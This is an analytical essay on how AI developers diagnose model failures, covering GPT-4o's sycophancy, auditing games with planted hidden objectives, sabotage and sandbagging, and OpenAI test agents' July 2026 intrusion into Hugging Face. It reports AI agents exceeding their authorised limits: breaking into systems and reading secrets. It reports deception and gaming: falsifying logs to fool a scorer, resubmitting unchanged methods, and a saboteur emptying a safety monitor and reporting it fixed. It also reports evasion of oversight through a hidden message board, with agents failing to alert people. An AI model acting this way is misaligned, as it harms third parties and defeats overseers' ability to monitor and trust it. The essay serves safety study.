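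Users can sometimes supply the large samples that these comparisons need. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of Claude Code covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 actions by the tool. She found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's findings did not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms she described closely match the three causes.

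### Rollback without a cause

A slow diagnosis doesn't always prolong the harm to users. In April 2025, OpenAI returned its users to an earlier model within five days of starting the GPT-4o release, before it had even a provisional explanation of the problem. Claude's routing bug lasted a month, although it had a precise cause and an ordinary fix. The quick rollback was better for OpenAI's users than a complete diagnosis two weeks later would have been.

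The reply holds only if there is a good version to return to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, and that GG was sycophantic too. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blaming "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". Going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. In March, before the April update, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

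On that evidence the rollback ended the worst of the flattery, but some of it continued until August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5. If F was the March update, the harm lasted more than four months. The New York Times journalists found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Their reporting can't show how many of these crises would have happened with a less flattering model.

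A rollback also gives no guidance for the next round of training. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warned that training a model not to flatter may teach it to avoid only the obvious flattery. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford told Goldman that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

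### What OpenAI established and what it judged

The rollback served as an experiment, because if a behaviour appears with an update and recedes when the company withdraws it, the update almost certainly caused it. But a rollback reverses every change at once, so it cannot show which one was responsible.

| Claim in OpenAI's second post | Status |
|---|---|
| The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic | Established |
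| The update added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | Established, as a record of what OpenAI did |
| No launch test measured sycophancy | Established, likewise |
| The changes together tipped the model towards sycophancy | "Early assessment" |
| They weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy back | Belief |
| User feedback amplified the shift | "Likely" |
| Memory made it worse | In some cases; no evidence of a broad effect |

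The software developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first post rather thin but thought the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, resembled a good outage postmortem (Willison, 2025). The second post merits the comparison for its timeline and its frank account of the decision to launch. However, it lacks the kind of test that confirmed the diagnosis at Cloudflare, in which engineers remove only the suspected cause and the failure disappears.

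Other accounts from the company are simpler. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the week of the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams met on the Monday, examined what had gone into the update and found that the cause was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. They don't describe how the teams tested this. The weighting could be the main cause within OpenAI's longer list, or just the explanation that people found easiest to believe.

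The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who posted that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Goldman reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback. In his version, OpenAI first instructed the model to match the user's tone and "vibe", and after the rollback to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI's list of causes does not include the prompt, although the company changed it on the Sunday night as a remedy. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

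Later research casts some doubt on the simplest explanation, that people reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot answers. In most comparisons in two of the datasets, and a large share in the third, the preferred answer and its rival were equally agreeable. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points of all comparisons, and much of this preference appeared where the user was right.

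Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, is an exception. The gap there was 23.4 points when a user made an invalid moral or personal claim. Of the three groups, those voters are probably the closest to people clicking thumbs up or down in ChatGPT. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper on training from human feedback, argues that training increases sycophancy whenever flattering answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers, so a modest bias in the clicks could still produce a large change in the model.

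The Meta researchers also gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question, and the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average. It rose for every model, and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. This makes memory a more likely cause than OpenAI's post suggests. But the profiles were synthetic, and the researchers did not test the April update. Only OpenAI could test it by retraining the model without one of the changes.

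### When "no single cause" may be premature

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its programming tool, Codex, later in 2025. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) and the Codex team reported on 31 October that they had found a combination of changes in behaviour and smaller faults behind the decline users complained of, but no single large cause.

A user, johnzfitch, disagreed. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, he dates a specific fault to a release of 1 October, in a security measure that runs before the main program starts. He reported it on 8 January 2026, 69 days after OpenAI published its findings, and included a way to reproduce it. This is his own account, and it doesn't prove that the fault caused the complaints. Still, investigators who had missed a bug would also conclude that the cause was "a combination of small things", so the verdict should stay provisional until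 somebody reproduces the failure.

### A test case from 2026: goblins

OpenAI's next well-documented behaviour problem was harmless, and the company traced it much further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often. No test failed and no code was broken. OpenAI saw no cause for alarm and did not pursue the problem until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became much more common.

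The investigation then went through these steps:

1. Analysts counted where the word appeared. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality that produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblins, which works out at about 78 times as many per response as in the rest.
2. They compared answers to the same task from the model's training, with and without creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to favour the creatures, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets.
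3. They tracked the words through training with and without the Nerdy instructions. Use rose by nearly the same proportion in both, so the habit was spreading beyond the personality that earned the reward.
4. They searched the training examples for GPT-5.5 and found many goblins there. Earlier models had probably written some of those examples, which would have reinforced the habit.

The goblin case partly supports the contrast. OpenAI published its explanation more than five months after it first measured the habit, far longer than the two weeks Anthropic needed for its three bugs. But for much of those five months nobody was looking very hard, so the delay overstates how much work the diagnosis took. The case also shows that engineers can find the cause of a failure even when there is no discrete bug, since they traced this one to a single reward signal. They had an advantage over the GPT-4o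 team, because a computer can count the word "goblin" in millions of answers without a grader or any information about whether the user was right.

The evidence is still weaker than a reproduction. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's responses. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but it did both at once and reported no comparison between models trained with and without the signal.

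GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the delay affected that model in a way a rollback could not have prevented. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the mentions.

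## Timed audits of models with a planted fault

Nobody outside OpenAI can check its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, because there is no known right answer to compare it with. Planting a fault provides a known answer, as it did for bugs in machine-learning code. In an "auditing game", one team trains a model to misbehave in a particular way, and other people try to work out what the team did without being told. These games are the only setting in which anyone has timed the diagnosis of a model's behaviour against a known answer.

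### A hidden aim and four teams

Anthropic's researchers ran the best-known auditing game in 2025 and published it as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, they trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a chatbot's answers during training, even at the expense of what people wanted. They invented 52 biases for these programs and taught the model about them. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so a model with this aim would add chocolate to dishes that don't need it. They then trained the model to hide the aim when questioned. The project took several months.

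Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three of them had its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a sample of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages through an API, the connection that outside programmers use, and failed despite extensive efforts.

Samuel Marks, a lead author, spoke of people spending "a few days" on such audits. VentureBeat doesn't give the exact time limit or any team's finishing time, so a few days is only a rough upper limit for the three teams that succeeded.

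Two techniques helped to expose the aim. The model had been trained to hide it only when writing as the assistant, so when researchers made it write the user's next message, it sometimes revealed the aim. They also used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into components people can try to interpret. Some components linked to the aim became active even while the model answered harmless questions.

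### What the training data contributed

The difference in the teams' results is weak evidence about the effect of access. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the API team. The successful teams all had both weights and data, so their results can't show which mattered more.

AI agents have since replayed the game. This gives better evidence because people can't play again once they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone found the aim in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools were key to winning, as was a search that finds passages in the training data by meaning.

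Searching the training data is useful because training a model to hide something changes its replies but not the data. An auditor who notices unwanted chocolate in the replies can look for passages about it. Auditors can therefore use training data much as breach investigators use logs, and the model cannot delete the data. A developer has the training data for its own model, but an outside evaluator may lack access to it, as the API team did.

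A 42% success rate is low for a pool of many agents. If each agent independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). If "many" means more than four, then either the agents kept making the same mistakes or the pooling step sometimes missed a right answer. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate how well the agents would do on an unfamiliar model.

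### Games with a time limit

Later games have clearer limits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners could spot sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tried Anthropic's usual pre-release checks on models trained to sabotage the company. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate.

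| Game | Auditor | Limit | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, without retraining the models | Team of 3 to 4 people | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models |
| Taylor and colleagues, with retraining | Team of 3 to 4 people | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person, with an agent's transcripts | 2 hours | 5 of 5 models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25,000 tokens, then ten guesses | 35.5% of attempts; 58.0% with the best tool |

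One person with two hours did far better than a team with 240 person-hours, most likely because the models differed in how much they concealed. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their three saboteur models to hide their sabotage. When one of them had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases and reported the problem fixed. An auditor who read that transcript would need little other evidence to identify the fault.

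Someone still had to find the transcript among the roughly 2,100 that the automated agent first produced, and the two hours appear to cover only the human review that followed. The agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging hid the few incriminating conversations. The auditor found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The opponents in Taylor and colleagues' study worked much harder to mislead the auditors. They trained the sandbagging models to copy a weaker model's answers, so the transcripts looked like honest work by a less able system. They also gave healthy models harmless oddities such as double negatives. In the first phase, each auditor had at least a full working week. The auditors missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three healthy models, so they judged one of the five models correctly. Random guessing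 would have averaged 2.5.

In the second phase, the auditors could retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved healthy models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Like a rollback, this kind of training can end a problem that nobody has diagnosed, and Taylor and colleagues advise developers to use it to remove possible sandbagging.

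*AuditBench* shows how much an audit's result depends on how the fault got into the model. Its 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest. The easy models had learned from documents that described the behaviour, and the hard ones from conversations that demonstrated it.

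The best tool made a model continue passages of plain text from varied openings written by another AI model. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models taught from documents. A related tool made models write the user's messages. One model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the auditing agent to the model's planted behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An auditor without the training data can therefore sometimes recover part of it from the model.

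Having the evidence was often not enough for a correct diagnosis. One model became steadily more excitable as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy even though it had summaries describing exactly that behavior. The scoring was also generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. An incident team with ten candidate explanations would still have to test them.

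### How an audit differs from an incident

The teams in Anthropic's 2025 game began at D, knowing that the model had a fault and that a single hidden aim caused it. By contrast, Anthropic's engineers took about three weeks to start investigating Claude's routing bug. The teams could also stop looking once they found the aim, whereas investigators of a real incident don't know how many causes there are. When auditors had to consider that a model might be healthy, as in the sandbagging game, false accusations became a large part of the problem.

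Planted behaviours may also be easier to find because researchers usually add them with a short burst of extra training on one subject, which changes a small, interpretable part of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour that emerges gradually over the whole of training could be more diffuse.

The real investigators had one advantage, because GPT-4o flattered people openly, whereas the planted models had learned to hide their faults. In *AuditBench*, the agent reliably identified flattery through ordinary conversation alone.

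This also shows the largest gap in the comparison, which is that most of the games test whether auditors can find what a model does rather than why. In *AuditBench*, "it flatters the user" can be a winning answer, but OpenAI knew that about GPT-4o within days and still had to find the cause. The 2025 game went deeper, since a single aim explained dozens of separate oddities. Success rates from the other games mostly measure detection, and their times probably underestimate how long it takes to find a cause.

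Anthropic's experience with real failures supports this. In its assessment of 2026 cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, the company reported that it "could not identify a single root cause". It hypothesised that biased reasoning had since declined in its models because of changes to their training environments. Its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, although the January game suggested that they would catch open sabotage. Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

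### Ten failures mitigated without a diagnosis

Automation could make real investigations faster than the games suggest. The *AuditBench* agent ran on a small model with a budget equivalent to perhaps 19,000 words, and a developer could use a stronger model with a far larger budget. New methods also keep appearing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes one that retrains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small fixed set of examples, which brings out hidden behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers them. It has worked in controlled settings so far, but nobody has compared it properly with other auditing methods.

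Agents have made more progress on mitigation. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers).

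Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on several public tests. It then tried to improve those scores, and could see what the other four had done. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

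Each method is scored by the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closes, so raising a model from 40 to 70 out of 100 counts as 50%. Anthropic reports results from 26% to 96% across the ten problems. The best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for 48 hours cost at most $960, excluding the hardware for training. In the same study, eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers proposed methods, the agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

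The agents received a definition of the misbehaviour and the names of the tests that measured it, and did not have to find out how the model had come to behave that way. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a remedy that doesn't depend on where the sycophancy came from. Some jailbreak methods came closer to a diagnosis, since they edited the part of the model's internal activity that governs refusals. That requires knowing how a model refuses, but not which training left it vulnerable to jailbreaks.

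This kind of mitigation would help most where a company, unlike OpenAI with GPT-4o, has no good version to go back to. In a trial closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to reduce all ten problems at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The work took longer than OpenAI's 24-hour rollback, but it gives developers another option.

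Retraining also has a risk that a rollback doesn't, because it adds a new change on top of whatever went wrong. Anthropic's workaround for Claude's word selection hid a second fault, and training away a symptom could also hide one. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so a model can score well on one test and still have the behaviour. The researchers did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. If the original cause is still in the training recipe, the problem could return in the next model, as OpenAI's goblins did.

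The method also can't start without a test for the behaviour, and OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy in April 2025. Another of Anthropic's auditing agents builds these tests from a description of a behaviour, and in 88% of attempts its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it. A developer could combine the two kinds of agent, but neither study tested the combination.

Speed is of little use if the results are wrong. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. A monitor caught them, and none became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a harder case, in which automated research looks convincing but contains critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Microsoft's account of its stolen key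 shows that people can also produce convincing but flawed explanations without AI. An agent that writes a plausible explanation in an hour shortens the time to find the cause only if somebody can test it, which may require another training run if the suspected cause is a change in training.

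## The intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face in July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to interact with Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software through a given flaw, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

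The incident was a security breach for Hugging Face and a model failure for OpenAI. Investigators had to identify the intruder and the damage, as after any breach, and also explain why the models behaved as they did. They had no known answer to check their explanation against, unlike researchers in an auditing game, where the model's flaw is planted deliberately.

### From the first warning to the published investigations

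The times below are in UTC and come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation the same day with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Date | Event | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages on an unauthorised message board | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; a team at OpenAI sees some of this | |
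| 27 June | An alert leads responders to ExploitGym; they let the test continue | |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal system, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's systems first leak internal information to the agents | F |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out | D, at the latest; M for Hugging Face |
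| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI points to unusual activity in its own systems | D for OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations | |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline | S for Hugging Face, in large part |
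| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their investigations | C, in part |

The intervals are:

- Time to detect at Hugging Face: at most about two and a half days.
- First disclosure: three days after the attack ended.
- OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible: nine days after the attack began, seven after it ended and four after Hugging Face's disclosure.
- Published investigations: 46 days after the attack began and 37 after OpenAI's discovery.

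The attack began on a Saturday, and the company later improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The response may therefore have been delayed for part of that weekend.

OpenAI's detection date is harder to establish. The alert on 19 July came 22 days after responders first linked ExploitGym to the message board and 54 days after a team saw agents using the internet without permission. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the intrusion. OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

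On 27 June, the on-call staff knew which test the agents came from and what they were using to communicate, but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the outage a week later, responders repaired the affected system, but the incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board. OpenAI's monitoring had worked both times, but the company was late to judge the activity dangerous.

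OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, but even a day's warning would have been enough to stop the test.

### Three questions with different answer times

The table counts days from 13 July, when Hugging Face had certainly detected the intrusion.

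| Question | First public answer | Fullest answer by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | 8 days (OpenAI knew after 7) | 44 days: the share of each model |
| What did the agents reach? | 3 days, provisional | 14 days for Hugging Face; 44 for OpenAI and others |
| What were the agents trying to do? | 8 days | 44 days, with two different accounts |
| Why had the models learned to behave like this? | 44 days | The same answer, without an independent check |

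When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had already concluded that an autonomous AI system was behind the attack, but it did not know which model. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert of 19 July showed no connection to Hugging Face either. Responders began stopping ExploitGym five and a half hours later, and before then agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's own stores. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service in its own investigation. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the story in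 *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

Each company had half of the evidence, and they found the source of the intrusion within a day of comparing what they had. They might have found it three days sooner if OpenAI's question on 17 July had been whether its own tests were involved.

OpenAI's first public explanation of the intrusion held up, but its details changed. OpenAI (2026) initially attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it added that the more capable model was a research prototype never intended for release. METR's investigators attributed about 95% of the agents in the attack to the prototype and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, though they could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

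### What the agents reached

In its first account, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. Its later timeline covers about 17,600 actions, according to skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The first account had already mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events, so Hugging Face had most of the raw record within three days and spent the next 11 days working out what it meant.

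noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the attack's length as four and a half days, while skybrian quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half. The longer figure includes activity outside Hugging Face, starting on 9 July, so the shorter one is the right figure for dwell time.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement that the agents accessed only five datasets belonging to customers, all apparently related to cyber tests. The only customer records they read were operational details of searches.

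According to OpenAI's August report, agents also ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face did not mention the code in its first disclosure. By 28 July, OpenAI had found that agents had used four accounts on four other services. The known scope kept growing for two weeks after the attack ended, mostly outside Hugging Face.

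Hugging Face estimates that AI models did in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines. METR's investigators ran into similar filters, and OpenAI had to give them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

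### Inferring a motive from reasoning and messages

In most breaches, investigators see only the traces an intruder leaves in the victim's systems. In this case, OpenAI had also kept the intruding models' "chain of thought", the text a model writes as it works towards its next action. "Motive" below means the purpose given in this text for an action. The term does not imply that a model has intentions in the human sense, or that the text shows everything that influenced the action.

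The method in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) had four main steps:

1. OpenAI supplied a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work.
2. The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow a plan from one agent to the next.
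3. They had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and label the reasons that agents gave for their actions.
4. They read a small selection themselves, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

They also checked whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

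About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. For 100 that joined during the busiest hour, the labels were as follows, and one agent could have several:

| Reason in the agent's chain of thought | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learn about ExploitGym's scorer, or get access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
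| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of the 100 was to understand the scorer, the program that marks the agents' answers, or to access its code. For about 30, it was to find solutions or other agents' attempts.

The agents had a reason to care about the scorer because many of their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out what the correct answers should look like. They did not submit them, because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Much of the attack was an attempt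 to get around this check, which OpenAI did not have.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI wrote on 21 July that "all evidence suggests" the models were focused on finding a solution to ExploitGym. Its August report still describes agents that looked for solutions online in order to cheat. METR's investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers was secondary.

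More published evidence supports METR's conclusion, but the two conclusions are more similar than they seem. Of the 100 agents, 89 expressed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and such records could reveal both the answers and how the scorer worked. The agent whose request started the search for Hugging Face credentials was interested in a restricted dataset of earlier attempts at a similar test. The 100 agents joined after the attack was under way, so they may not represent those that began it.

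The difference matters for prevention. A developer who thinks the agents wanted answers might keep them off the internet, but that would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were looking for a way to fool the scorer.

Accounts disagree more about whether the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. On 29 July Fortune (2026) reported that the models may not have considered the work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could judge only from the agents' actions. The chains of thought show that agents often recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part for ethical reasons, but such concerns rarely changed what agents did. In the whole set, METR found three to six agents that considered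 alerting a person, but none that alerted anyone.

### How confident the investigators were

METR's investigators call their answers preliminary and say they are less sure of this incident than of simpler ones. Their main worry is GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI that did most of the reading. It made errors they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the AI's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

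Most of the transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% of them agents had falsified the record of some commands. All the falsified entries METR found were small tests by agents trying to fool the scorer. The investigators could not rule out a large falsification, because a successful one would be harder to detect.

OpenAI also set the dates the work covered and could remove confidential material. Fortune (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, while METR gives 26 June to 13 July, with almost all of the transcripts from 7 July onwards. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

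Three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, and each visit led to substantial revisions. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The later set of nearly 1,200 covered almost every agent that had used the main board. The investigators therefore spent most of the four weeks before publication getting a fuller record, analysing it and agreeing with OpenAI on what they could publish.

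### Why the models had learned to behave this way

The agents' stated aims do not explain how they came to attack another company. OpenAI names three conditions that came together: impossible tasks, models trained to keep working for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their own tasks. It then searched records of earlier training for similar behaviour.

Over the training runs that led to the prototype, agents had increasingly cheated on tasks and probed the surrounding computer systems. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases rose sharply. In some examples, training rewarded an agent for an answer it had obtained by breaking out of its limits, which reinforced the behaviour.

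This explanation is plausible and more specific than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's flattery. But as with the goblins, a trend alone isn't enough to identify which rewards were responsible. Identifying them would require training a comparable model without those rewards and giving it the same impossible tasks. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and its investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation, including the role of particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

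Containing the model was sensible after an attack on another company, but it also made the model harder to study. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on 25 July and locked away its weights, and METR's investigators could not query it. Like investigators of a security breach, they could read the records but could not rerun the event. OpenAI still has the weights, however, so it could repeat the test later in a safer setting.

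OpenAI ran one relevant experiment after the incident, a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses in normal service. Those measures would reduce the behaviour, but the experiment does not explain why it occurred.

### Three other intrusions by AI agents

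Three further cases came to light in 2026. One of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Google confirmed an incident during a test of its Gemini model. The table gives ranges where only the month is known.

| Incident | Began | Next known date | Days between | What the interval measures |
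|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July | About 2 | The victim's detection, at the latest |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 | OpenAI's discovery of its own role |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 | Discovery |
| Anthropic's tests | April | 30 July | 91 to 120 | Disclosure only |
| Gemini test | May | September | 93 to 152 | Confirmation only |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion well within Mandiant's 14-day median, while discovery in the Medicare case took at least three times that median. The other two intervals can't be compared with the median, because Anthropic and Google may have known about their incidents for weeks before disclosing them. Four cases are also far too few for an average.

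When an AI developer's agents break into another company, the victim and the developer each have their own detection time. Mandiant's figure corresponds to the victim's. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion about a week before OpenAI understood what its agents had done, even though OpenAI had more detailed records.
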